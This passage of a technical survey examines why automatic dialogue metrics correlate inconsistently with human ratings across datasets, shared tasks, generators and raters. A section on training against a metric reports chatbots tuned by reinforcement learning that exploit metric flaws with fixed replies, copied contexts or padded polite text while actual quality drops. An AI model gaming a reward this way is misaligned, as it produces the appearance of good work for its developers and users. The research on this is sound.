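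That may be right, but context length is hard to separate from dataset here. The average context has 12 to 31 words in six of the nine turn-level datasets, about 90 in FED, 98 in USR-PersonaChat and 236 in USR-TopicalChat. A group of long contexts therefore consists mostly of Topical-Chat conversations, with that dataset's generators and raters. HolisticEval's results on individual datasets also fit the explanation poorly, since its correlation is 0.670 where contexts average 14 words and -0.147 where they average 236.

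### Relevance metrics that change sign

Overall quality is hard for a metric to measure, and raters may weigh fluency, interest and accuracy differently. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz asked whether metrics generalize better across datasets when they measure only relevance, meaning whether a reply is on topic. They compared six existing approaches on four datasets with human ratings of relevance, and added GRADE and DynaEval, which measure the related quality of coherence. The datasets were HUMOD (1,000 test responses), USR-TopicalChat (180), Pang and colleagues' set (200) and FED (375).

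The table shows Spearman correlations for some of the metrics. Cosine similarity compares the average word vectors of context and reply. Normalized probability is the part of HolisticEval that rescales the log-probability a language model gives to the reply. Next-turn BERT is a BERT model that Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz fine-tuned on HUMOD to tell the true next turn from a random one. IDK is their own metric.

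| Metric | HUMOD | USR-TopicalChat | Pang and colleagues' set | FED (relevance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.09 | 0.26 | -0.02 | 0.11 |
| Normalized probability | 0.19 | -0.24 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| FED's relevance score | -0.06 | -0.08 | -0.26 | 0.15 |
| GRADE | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Next-turn BERT | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| IDK | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Normalized probability's correlation with human ratings falls from 0.65 on the dataset of the team that proposed it to -0.24 on USR-TopicalChat. The 95% intervals (0.56 to 0.72 and -0.37 to -0.10) do not overlap, so chance does not explain the drop. Filtering replies like those in USR-TopicalChat with this metric would tend to keep the less relevant ones. A possible cause is that people wrote a third of the replies in that dataset, and people often write things to which a language model assigns low probability.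 One of the four Transformer settings, by contrast, always picks the most probable next word. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz conclude that normalized probability and the FED scores are overfitted to their creators' datasets.

They also found a disagreement with the earlier comparison. Yeh and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.507 for FED on Pang and colleagues' set, but the parts of FED meant to measure relevance correlate at about -0.25 there. The first figure is for FED's combined scores and the second is for only two of its eighteen qualities, so FED can correlate well with human ratings on a relevance dataset for reasons that have little to do with its relevance score.

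The IDK metric is an attempt to get steadier results from a simpler model. BERT's original training included a task in which it had to decide whether one passage follows another, and for that task it condenses the pair into a vector x of 768 numbers. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz leave BERT as it is and fit only a logistic regression on top:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here p is the relevance score, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. The training data are 3,750 human dialogues without ratings. Each context appears with its real reply, for which p should be near 1, and again with "i don't know", for which p should be near 0. The metric is named after this reply, which is the only negative example. Training minimizes the usual prediction error plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights, a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.

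The penalty removes most of the weights. When the researchers kept only the 7 largest of the 768 weights and set the rest to zero, BERT did its original next-passage task just as well on three collections of English text. They think one negative example is enough because, with so few dimensions left, the model only has to find roughly where the boundary lies. Without the penalty, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on HUMOD and from 0.53 to 0.29 on Pang and colleagues' set. Replacing "i don't know" with random replies made little difference, with slightly better results on those two datasets and slightly worse results on the other two. Training on Topical-Chat instead of HUMOD gave almost identical results. The researchers admit that they have no theoretical reason to expect these findings to carry over to new conversations, and that "i don't know" is sometimes a perfectly relevant answer.

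To measure sensitivity to the dataset, they divide a metric's best Spearman correlation by its worst, counting FED's correctness ratings as a fifth dataset. A ratio near 1 means that the metric does about equally well everywhere, and a negative ratio means that its correlation changes sign. IDK's ratio is 0.58 / 0.15 = 3.9. The three versions of next-turn BERT have ratios between 6.2 and 11.6, so IDK's is 37% to 66% lower, which is the reduction the paper claims. Normalized probability has a ratio of -2.7, and GRADE's is infinite because its worst correlation rounds to 0.00.

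The ratio depends on the smallest correlation, which sampling error disturbs most in relative terms. IDK's worst value of 0.15 has an interval of 0.05 to 0.25, so its ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12. Next-turn BERT's 0.10 rests on 180 responses and is compatible with zero, so the gap between the two metrics' ratios, 3.9 and 6.2, could easily be noise. The ratio also doesn't measure how good a metric is. A metric with correlations between 0.10 and 0.12 everywhere would have a ratio of only 1.2 but be nearly useless, while GRADE, which has the highest correlations on two of the four datasets, ranks among the worst.

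Still, the evidence for IDK is better than for most new metrics, because Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz made their design choices on separate parts of HUMOD and USR-TopicalChat and used the other two datasets only for testing.

### Competitions with hidden ratings

In shared tasks, organizers collect human ratings, keep them secret, and use them to score the metrics that competing teams submit. Nobody can tune or design a metric to fit the test ratings. The Dialog System Technology Challenge had such a track for dialogue metrics in three rounds, DSTC10 to DSTC12.

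Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021, *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*) released 14 rated datasets for development in DSTC10 and held back five for the test. Teams could tune on the development ratings but not train a model directly on them. Two of the test sets, Topical-DSTC10 and Persona-DSTC10, have 4,500 and 5,000 responses from systems ranging from an LSTM to GPT-3, together with human replies. Raters scored each response for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. The other three sets are smaller and rated for only one quality each, and one of them, JSALT, contains only human replies.

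The organizers computed a Spearman correlation for each quality in each dataset, 11 in all, and ranked the nine teams by the unweighted average. Eight of the 11 correlations come from the two large datasets, so those two largely determine the average. The last column of the table instead weights the five datasets equally, using the organizers' average for each dataset.

| Entry | Development average | Test average, official | Test average, equal weight per dataset |
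|---|---|---|---|
| Team 7 | 0.522 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Team 8 | 0.394 | 0.282 | 0.261 |
| Team 6 | 0.392 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
| Team 5 | 0.389 | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Team 1 | 0.337 | 0.278 | 0.306 |
| Team 9 | 0.314 | 0.269 | 0.285 |
| Baseline | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.182 |

Team 7 led the development ranking by a wide margin but came last in the test. The organizers call this surprising and give no cause. Overfitting to the development ratings could explain the drop, as could a submission file with its rows in the wrong order. The Spearman correlation between the development and test rankings is 0.27 across all nine teams and 0.81 without Team 7. For the other teams, the development data therefore predicted the order reasonably well, but the scores less well, since the five best teams all scored lower on the hidden data.

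The official winner also depends on the averaging, and Team 1 would have won if every dataset had equal weight. Neither scheme is wrong, but the official one counts two datasets four times each, and a reader who wants to know which metric is best for new conversations has no obvious reason to do that.

Team 5 entered MME-CRS, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe. It combines seven scores in five groups: fluency, relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity. To set the weights for each quality, the team measured how well each score correlated with human ratings of that quality on 300 dialogues from each development set. They replaced negative correlations with zero, raised the rest to a power d and divided each result by the total. With d = 2, correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.16 and 0.04, giving weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They then averaged the weights over the development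 sets. Equal weights would have lowered the test average from 0.310 to 0.276, and removing both relevance and topic coherence would have lowered it to 0.111.

MME-CRS had quite different correlations depending on the test set and the question:

| Test set | Appropriateness | Content | Grammar | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-DSTC10 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Persona-DSTC10 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
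| ESL | 0.41 | | | |
| NCM | 0.30 | | | |
| JSALT | 0.12 | | | |

The highest average correlation, about 0.3, therefore doesn't match the metric's correlation in any particular use. It understates the correlation with human ratings of relevance in persona chats and greatly overstates the correlation with ratings of grammar in conversations about supplied facts.

The margins at the top are small, and neither account gives an interval or a significance test for them. Team 5 beat Team 8 by 0.014 in the organizers' figures. The MME-CRS paper reports a lead of 0.011 over second place and a winning average of 0.310 instead of 0.296, so the two averages differ by at least as much as the winner's lead. The team's five submitted versions ranged from 0.296 to 0.310, so picking the best rather than the worst also gained more than the 0.011 lead. About 80% of the lead came from the three smaller datasets,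 and the top two teams were never more than 0.01 apart on the eight correlations from the large ones. However, MME-CRS had a higher average than the runner-up on all five datasets. The organizers also found that the two teams' scores were similar, which makes a paired test more sensitive, so such a test might well have confirmed their order.

DSTC11 extended the track to English, Chinese and Spanish. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations averaged over qualities within each language and then over the three languages. The best entry combined scores from a multilingual encoder with scores from ChatGPT, a language-model judge, and reached average correlations of 0.488 for single turns and 0.685 for whole dialogues.

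The second figure is less reliable than it looks. The dialogue-level test had 99 English dialogues, 175 Chinese and 3 Spanish, and each language counted for a third, so one Spanish dialogue had 58 times the weight of a Chinese one. With three items, a Spearman correlation can only be 0, ±0.5, ±0.87 or ±1. The winning entry and the baseline have the same Spanish average, 0.8080, which is the highest figure for either. Without Spanish, the winner's average falls to 0.624 and the baseline's from 0.505 to 0.353. The order stays the same, and the organizers warn that the Spanish result is not significant.

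A second DSTC11 task tested whether metrics hold up when the English text is paraphrased. The baseline had the highest dialogue-level correlation, 0.480, while the team that had won the multilingual task got 0.303. On the English dialogues in the multilingual task, that team had beaten the baseline by 0.534 to 0.241. The paraphrase task had only 59 dialogues, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.26 to 0.66 for a correlation of 0.48 and 0.05 to 0.52 for a correlation of 0.30. The reversal could reflect the paraphrases, the team's changes to its training for that task, or chance.

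*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a DSTC12 task in which teams scored whole dialogues on ten qualities, including empathy, trust and curiosity. Students chatted with one of six chatbots for about 15 turns and then rated the conversation. The test set had 120 conversations. Teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the strongest language-model judges could do. Only two teams entered, and neither beat the baseline, a plain prompt to the small language model Llama-3-8B.

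The organizers ranked entries by their average absolute correlation, because a team might have scored some quality on a reversed scale. This rule also gives credit to a metric whose scores fall as human ratings rise. The table therefore adds the ordinary average, in which negative correlations count against an entry, and the number of correlations that are significant with 120 conversations, which requires a correlation of about 0.18.

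| Entry | Average absolute correlation | Average with signs | Significant correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.168 | 0.122 | 4 of 10 |
| Team 1 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 3 of 10 |
| Team 2 | 0.136 | 0.090 | 3 of 10 |

If the averages keep the signs of the correlations, the two teams swap ranks. Team 1's correlation for skill was -0.22, and taking its absolute value raised the team's official average even though its scores for that quality ran in the wrong direction. With absolute values, a metric that assigned random scores to 120 conversations would also average about 0.07 instead of zero, so the three entries were between 0.06 and 0.10 above chance. The DSTC12 organizers write that most correlations were significant, but by the usual formula for significance only 10 of the 30 are.

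The organizers publish no confidence intervals here either. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09. The average of ten would have a standard error of about 0.03 if the ten were independent, but it is probably larger because the students' ratings of different qualities probably rose and fell together. The baseline's lead of 0.018 over Team 1 is too small to show that the baseline was the better metric.

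### Datasets that differ in several ways at once

Studies of this design show that correlations change from one dataset to the next, and the changes are far too large to be noise. They are much worse at showing why. GRADE's correlation falls from 0.566 on GRADE-ConvAI2 to 0.200 on USR-TopicalChat, and nearly everything else changes at the same time:

| | GRADE-ConvAI2 | USR-TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|
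| Conversations | Persona chats | Chats about supplied facts |
| Average context | 23 words | 236 words |
| Generators | Transformer, DialoGPT, two rankers | One Transformer under four settings, and people |
| Raters | 8–10 crowdworkers | 3 researchers |
| Question | Coherence | Overall quality |
| Relation to GRADE | Its creators' own | Another team's |

Any of these, alone or together, could account for the drop. More datasets of the same kind would be of limited help in separating them, because new ones tend to differ from the old in all these respects. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that most large rating efforts define a new annotation scheme, and that researchers use different terms for the same quality. Two datasets may also use one word, such as coherence, to mean different things. Rater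 agreement also varies widely. The DSTC10 organizers list Spearman correlations between raters of 0.38 for GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues and 0.84 for HUMOD.

With nine datasets and at least five features that vary, a regression of the correlations on the features would leave almost no degrees of freedom for estimating error. Several features are also correlated, since the datasets with the longest contexts mostly have researchers or paid testers as raters and questions about overall quality.

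A few pairs of datasets come closer to a controlled comparison, and the best pair is Topical-DSTC10 and Persona-DSTC10. The DSTC10 organizers built both with the same survey and nearly the same generators, so they differ mainly in the conversations. All five leading teams had higher correlations on the persona chats for all four qualities, and for MME-CRS the gap was between 0.10 and 0.15. With thousands of responses in each set, this is a real effect of the kind of conversation, though it could come from the subject matter, the longer contexts in Topical-Chat, or how consistently people could rate the replies.

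In the same table, the question raters answer has an even larger effect. The responses and generators are fixed within Persona-DSTC10, but the correlation of MME-CRS ranges from 0.22 for grammar to 0.55 for relevance. This is surely due in part to the metric, which relies heavily on its relevance and topic scores. The ratings may also contribute, because most of the generators write grammatical sentences, leaving little variation in grammar for any metric to predict.

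DSTC12 provides weak evidence that the generator affects how well metrics correlate with human ratings. All the metrics in that contest rated one of the six chatbots, Mistral-Nemo, higher than the students did. The organizers think this is probably why correlations were much lower on the test set than on the development set, which had no Mistral-Nemo conversations. But there were only about 20 conversations per chatbot, and the students, the period and the other chatbots also differed between the two sets.

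## Experiments that change the response generator

Comparisons across datasets change the generator along with the conversations, the raters and the question the raters are asked. Some experiments come closer to changing only the generator. They either compute a metric's correlation with human ratings separately for each of several systems, or train a system to score highly on the metric and examine its responses. Two statistical effects complicate the results because they can change a correlation even if the metric scores each response as accurately as before.

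### Pooling responses from several generators

Suppose generators A and B each write 500 responses. Within each generator, metric scores and human ratings are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, but B's responses average 2 points higher than A's on both. Each generator's average is then 1 point from the overall average, so pooling the responses raises the variance of both the scores and the ratings from 1 to 2. The gap between the generators also produces a covariance of 1. The pooled correlation is therefore 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5, even though the correlation within each generator is 0. It would be 0.2 with a gap of 1 point and 0.69 with a gap of 3 points.

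*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives the general rule for data that fall into groups:

pooled r = ηx × ηy × r(between) + √((1 − ηx²) × (1 − ηy²)) × r(within)

Here ηx² is the share of the variance in metric scores that lies between generators, and ηy² is the same share for the ratings. The between-generator correlation uses each generator's average metric score and average rating, weighted by its number of responses. The within-generator correlation uses the metric scores and ratings after subtracting each generator's averages.

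In the five-response example from the first section, the turn-level correlation was 0.8 under both ways of dividing the responses among generators A, B and C, so the pooled figure is not very informative.

| Responses by A, B and C | Variance between generators | Between-generator correlation | Within-generator correlation | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3; 4 and 5 | 90% | 1 | -1 | 0.8 |
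| 1 and 4; 3; 2 and 5 | 10% | -1 | 1 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the metric ranks the generators correctly but gets every comparison within a generator wrong. In the second row, it does the reverse.

This effect could be large in real rated datasets. In USR-TopicalChat, people wrote one in five replies, and those replies have an average rating of 4.80, compared with about 2.46 for the four Transformer variants. If the ratings within each source had a standard deviation of 1 point, a metric that gave 1 to the human replies and 0 to the rest would have a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings. The best single metric that Yeh and colleagues tested on the same replies reached 0.412.

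Pooling groups can also reverse a correlation. In an example from *A Unified Theory of Scale*, the correlation is 0.63 within each group but -0.60 overall, because three-quarters of the variance lies between groups and the group averages are negatively correlated.

### Range restriction

Suppose that a metric's score is 0.6 times the true quality of a response plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that quality has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is 0.6. If a new set of responses varies only half as much in quality, the noise stays the same while the signal halves. The new correlation is

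r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where u is the new standard deviation of quality divided by the old one. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.3 / √0.73 = 0.35.

The formula comes from research on selection tests, where an employer or university sees later performance only for the applicants it accepted. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes this case, which psychologists call direct range restriction or Thorndike's Case 2. The formula assumes a straight-line relation and constant noise. Human ratings also contain noise, so the measured correlation falls further. If the ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with true quality in the original set, an observed correlation of 0.6 would fall to 0.29 instead of 0.35.

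Correlations also drop in other fields when the recordings or systems compared have similar scores. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) divided speech recordings into four groups by listeners' average scores and found that PESQ, a standard speech-quality metric, correlated less with listeners' scores within the groups than across all recordings. In summarization, *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that the correlation of ROUGE-1 with human judgements is close to 0 among systems with similar scores.

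Range restriction can shrink a correlation but can't change its sign, and it should weaken the correlations of all metrics that score the same responses. These two properties make it possible to check whether range restriction explains a particular result.

### Generated and retrieved replies

Yeh and colleagues computed each metric's correlation with human ratings separately for responses a model had composed (generative) and existing replies it had selected (retrieval). They don't state the group sizes, but their significance stars imply about 900 generative and 600 retrieved responses. The p-values below assume these sizes and independent responses.

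| Metric | Pearson, generative | Pearson, retrieval | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.130 | 0.402 | <0.001 |
| FlowScore | 0.236 | -0.059 | <0.001 |
| USL-H | 0.126 | 0.307 | <0.001 |
| GRADE | 0.300 | 0.435 | 0.003 |
| DEB | 0.281 | 0.307 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.89 |

USR seems to have a specific difficulty with generated replies, since a narrower range of quality among them doesn't explain its drop in correlation from 0.402 to 0.130. For range restriction alone to cause that drop, the spread of quality would have to be 0.30 times as large. The same restriction would lower GRADE from 0.435 to 0.14 and DEB from 0.307 to 0.10, but they fell only to 0.300 and 0.281.

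Yeh and colleagues suggest that the result arises because generated replies are longer and more complex. Another possible cause is that part of USR learned to reject random turns, which resemble a ranker's typical mistake, a fluent human sentence that doesn't fit the context. The result conflicts with Mehri and Eskenazi's warning about using USR on systems that select stored replies.

FlowScore's figures are harder to trust. The metric can only score dialogues of more than three utterances, and Yeh and colleagues give no FlowScore results for the three GRADE datasets, whose contexts have two utterances. Those are the only datasets in their comparison with rankers among the generators, so it's unclear what the -0.059 measures. The 0.236 is also odd, because FlowScore's highest turn-level correlation on any single dataset was 0.118. Pooling responses from several datasets probably raised it,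 since differences between datasets can produce a correlation just as differences between generators can.

The split also does not control for differences among the several models in the generative group, and the two groups' conversations may come from different mixtures of datasets.

### A recurrent model and a Transformer

A cleaner design keeps the conversations, the raters and the number of responses the same and changes only the generator. Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *PONE*, came close to this. They trained a recurrent sequence-to-sequence model and a Transformer on DailyDialog and on the Cornell corpus of film dialogue, drew 100 responses from each of the four combinations, and had three volunteers rate them from 1 to 6. These are some of the Pearson correlations:

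| Metric | Recurrent, DailyDialog | Transformer, DailyDialog | Recurrent, Cornell | Transformer, Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 0.400 | 0.475 | 0.319 | 0.353 |
| BERTScore | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.265 | 0.229 |
| ROUGE | 0.251 | 0.345 | 0.064 | 0.223 |
| Greedy matching | 0.255 | 0.361 | 0.051 | -0.035 |
| Vector extrema | 0.346 | 0.151 | 0.034 | -0.051 |
| BLEU-4 | -0.097 | 0.118 | 0.187 | 0.139 |

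Lan and colleagues tested 11 metrics, which gives 22 comparisons between the two generators on the same corpus. None of the differences is significant, and the smallest p-value is 0.13. Changing the corpus while keeping the type of generator gives another 22 comparisons. Four of those have p-values below 0.05, but even the smallest, 0.004, doesn't pass a Bonferroni correction. If anything, the corpus mattered more than the generator.

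With 100 responses per group, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It had 80% power only for differences about as large as that between correlations of 0.10 and 0.46. USR's correlations for generated and retrieved replies differed by less than that.

The two generators were also similar, since both compose replies word by word after training on the same conversations. A larger test in the same paper used longer contexts and 300 responses from each of two other models, HRED and the newer ReCoSa. All six metrics correlated more strongly with human ratings on HRED's responses. BERTScore had the largest gap, 0.34 against 0.21 (p = 0.08). Four of the six metrics are versions of PONE, so the agreement among the six is weaker evidence than it seems.

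The generator can also affect how much raters agree with each other, and low agreement limits how well a metric can correlate with their ratings. On the Cornell film dialogue, the average correlation between two volunteers was 0.41 for the recurrent model's replies and 0.14 for the Transformer's.

### A judge on a system near the ceiling

Raters give many replies from current chatbots the top score, a problem that the 2020 systems didn't create. One clear example is *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether an emotional support chatbot remembers a user's earlier conversations. GPT-4o plays the user, then rates each dialogue from 1 to 5 on memory, personalization and emotional support. The paper checks these ratings against human ratings of two versions of a chatbot built on Mistral-24B. One version had the user's full history in its input, and the other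 had only a few past sessions retrieved by search.

| | Full history | Retrieved sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with human ratings | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Weighted Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Same rating as the human | 70% | 86.7% |
| Average difference in points | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The judge's scores correlated much more strongly with human ratings on the full-history version, but matched them exactly more often on the retrieval version. Chen and colleagues attribute the low correlation on the retrieval version to human ratings that clustered at the maximum. GPT-4o also gave that version an average of 4.90 on all three qualities.

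The paper reports 30 dialogue examples, and the agreement rates are 21 and 26 out of 30, so there seem to be 30 ratings per system. If those ratings are independent, the 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.80 for the first correlation and -0.17 to 0.52 for the second, and the difference between them has a p-value of 0.06. For exact agreement, the intervals are 52% to 83% and 70% to 95%. Neither measure is enough to conclude that the judge did better on one system than on the other.

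Each figure may also come from fewer than 30 dialogues. The judge's average scores in the main results are all multiples of 1/19, which suggests 19 dialogues per system, and each dialogue gets three ratings. If the 30 ratings came from 10 dialogues and the three ratings of each dialogue were strongly correlated, the intervals would widen to about -0.03 to 0.90 and -0.49 to 0.74.

When nearly all ratings are at the top of the scale, a single rating can change the correlation a lot. Suppose people give 5 to 27 of 30 dialogues and 4 to the other three, while a judge gives 4 to two dialogues, one of which people also rated 4, and 5 to the rest. The two agree on 27 of 30 ratings, and the correlation is 0.36. If the judge instead gives that matching 4 to a dialogue that people rated 5, they still agree on 25 of 30, but the correlation falls to -0.09.

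Exact agreement is a poor replacement, because a judge that always answered 5 would agree with people on 90% of those dialogues. Because almost every dialogue gets the same rating, there are few distinctions to capture, and high agreement is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' claim that the judge captures "meaningful distinctions". More dialogues from the same system would narrow the intervals, but a harder set of conversations or a finer scale would help more.

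### Metrics that share a model or training data with the generator

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) infer in *SLIDE* that a language-model judge has an "inherent advantage" when it scores responses written by the same model. They tested judges on 600 responses from each of three datasets. People wrote the responses in DailyDialog++, while GPT-4 wrote the added responses in the other two. The GPT-4-based metrics had the strongest correlations with human ratings on the two GPT-4-written sets.

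Their own results give this little support. The table compares plain prompts to GPT-4 and to Google's Gemini, and adds two other metrics.

| Metric (Pearson) | DailyDialog++ (people) | PersonaChat (GPT-4) | TopicalChat (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| Gemini | 0.660 | 0.719 | 0.701 |
| GPT-4's lead over Gemini | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| LLM-Chiang, another GPT-4 judge | 0.723 | 0.701 | 0.678 |
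| BERTScore | 0.419 | 0.465 | 0.525 |

GPT-4's lead over Gemini is slightly smaller on the text that GPT-4 wrote, whereas it should be larger there if using the same model as generator and evaluator helped. LLM-Chiang, which also uses GPT-4, does worse on both GPT-4-written sets. BERTScore improves on them although it does not use GPT-4, so those sets may be easier. Each context in them comes with both valid replies and irrelevant ones designed to look relevant, a mixture that widens the range of quality and raises most correlations.

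Correlation is also a weak tool for detecting favouritism. If a judge adds the same bonus to every response from its own model, this does not change the correlation in a dataset written by that model alone, but lowers it in a pool of responses from several models. For example, if two generators are equally good and the judge's correlation is 0.6 within each, scoring one of them 2 standard deviations too high reduces the pooled correlation to 0.42.

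Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz raised a related concern about shared training data. If a metric and a generator have learned the same patterns, the metric could score the generator's typical faults as normal, which would lower the correlation within that generator. The concern is reasonable, but a good test would have to train the metric and the generator on each of two collections and compare all four pairings on the same contexts. The advantage that metrics had on their own datasets in Yeh and colleagues' comparison can't settle the question, because those datasets also differ from the others in several other ways. ADEM's leave-one-generator-out test addressed a different question, the effect of leaving a generator out of the metric's training ratings.

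### Training a generator against the metric

All the correlations so far describe responses that someone's system happened to produce. When a development team uses a metric to tune its system, the responses change, and the tuning favours responses that the metric overrates.

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) checked six metrics against crowdworkers' ratings of 600 to 800 responses per dataset. They then used each metric as the reward for training the chatbot Blenderbot by reinforcement learning, which makes replies that the metric scores highly more likely. They repeated each experiment ten times and kept the run with the highest score. The chatbot nearly always ended up giving the same reply to every context, copying the context back, or filling a fixed template with words from the context.

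The table gives results on PersonaChat. The first column is each metric's Spearman correlation with the human ratings, and the others are the metric's average scores. ATT is a classifier trained to distinguish human replies from machine ones, and BlenderLM is the probability that Blender's language model assigns to the reply.

| Metric | Correlation | Original Blenderbot | Human replies | Blenderbot's final habit |
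|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | 0.605 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 0.977 (fixed reply) |
| USR, combined | 0.585 | 6.797 | 7.512 | 7.542 (copying) |
| MAUDE | 0.357 | 0.844 | 0.951 | 0.933 (fixed reply) |
| USR, masked-word part | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.852 (fixed reply) |
| BlenderLM | 0.266 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.250 (fixed reply) |
| ATT | -0.099 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.813 (fixed reply) |

A good correlation with human ratings did not stop a metric from overrating a stock reply. The retrieval part of USR had the highest correlation, and by Deriu and colleagues' averages it also ranked the eight sources of replies (seven systems and people) in exactly the same order as the raters did. An unrelated metric would match or reverse that order about once in 20,000 tries. Yet USR's retrieval part scored a single remark about loving music, sent in answer to everything, above the human replies.

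Deriu and colleagues collected no human ratings of the final replies and judged them poor by inspection. Some, such as a question about the other person's hobbies, would be acceptable once in many conversations and are poor only because the system sends them every time. A turn-level metric can't detect this repetition because it scores each reply within a single conversation. Deriu and colleagues also kept the best-scoring of ten runs, so the results show how much tuning can distort a metric in a bad case. A few rounds of choosing settings would distort it less.

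*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) supplies the missing human judgement and uses a language-model judge. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict the next turn in DailyDialog conversations. A second copy of the model rewarded each reply for similarity in meaning to the real next turn and for keeping the same information. The reward rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering.

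Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

| Model | Share of comparisons won against the human reply |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge's scores | 0% |
| Trained to predict the human replies | 47.25% |
| The same goal, with reasoning before the reply | 49.75% |

Training on the judge's scores made the model much worse even as its scores rose. Its replies became long and overly polite, repeated details of the conversation, and sometimes offered several options in brackets. Filters and a length penalty stopped some of these problems, but others appeared.

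Gandhi and colleagues had validated their choice of judge beforehand. On 50 rated samples, scores from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than Qwen, correlated above 0.5 with human ratings for both qualities they used as rewards. A correlation of 0.5 on 50 items has a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.68. They then chose Qwen for training because it was cheaper and its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. But if Qwen correlates 0.5 with Claude and Claude correlates 0.5 with people, the correlation between Qwen and people can be anywhere from -0.5 to 1.

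Even a direct correlation of 0.5 with human ratings would apply only to ordinary replies. If it held for every reply the model could write, picking the highest-scored of 16 candidates would raise quality by about 0.9 standard deviations on average. The correlation stops holding once training produces replies unlike any in the validation sample. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but they did not train a model against it, so it may have weaknesses of its own.

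### Which correlation to report

A within-generator correlation measures how well a metric separates a system's better replies from its worse ones. A team needs this if it uses a metric to choose among its chatbot's candidate replies or to find the worst replies in its logs. A correlation pooled across systems doesn't measure this, because it can be high even if the metric only distinguishes one system's replies from another's. When the team is choosing between replies to the same message, the comparison should also be within each context.

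The pooled correlation is the right one for a collection of replies from many systems, such as one that a team wants to filter for training data. It applies to a new collection only if the systems and the differences in quality between them are similar to those in the original dataset. If the original dataset includes both human replies and replies from weak models, its pooled correlation will be too high for a collection of replies from current chatbots.

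A metric with a low within-generator correlation can still be useful for choosing between systems, because that use depends on the system-level correlation. People have made an equivalent mistake with entrance examinations, judging them by how well they predicted the order of merit among admitted students, when their purpose was to separate those students from rejected applicants. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this a "time-honoured fallacy", and *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* finds that it is still common.

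A team that trains a system on a metric's scores cannot rely on these correlations alone and needs new human ratings of the system's output after training.

Reporting all of these correlations takes little extra work, since they use the same data. Researchers can subtract each generator's average from its metric scores and ratings and correlate what remains. They can also report the standard deviation of each generator's ratings so that readers can see any range restriction. In USR-TopicalChat each source has only 60 responses, so a correlation for one source must reach 0.25 to be significant. Combining the five sources after subtracting their averages lowers the threshold to about 0.11.

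## Experiments that change the raters or the rating protocol

A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on who rated the responses and how. If a second group rated the same responses, the correlation would change. Some of that change is random error, which a formula can predict. The rest arises when different raters or instructions lead to ratings of different things.

### How rater noise limits a correlation

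Suppose that the true quality of a set of responses has a variance of 0.3, and that each rating adds an independent error with a variance of 0.7. The reliability of a single rater is the share of the variance that comes from quality, here 0.3. Two such raters' scores would also have a correlation of 0.3, which is how researchers usually estimate reliability. Averaging three ratings cuts the error variance to 0.7 / 3 = 0.233, so the reliability of the average is 0.3 / 0.533 = 0.56. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result from the single-rater reliability R₁ and the number of raters k:

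Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

A perfect metric, which gives every response its true quality, has a correlation of √Rₖ with the average rating. Other metrics can exceed this correlation only by chance in a small sample or by learning these raters' errors.

| Raters per response | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
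| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

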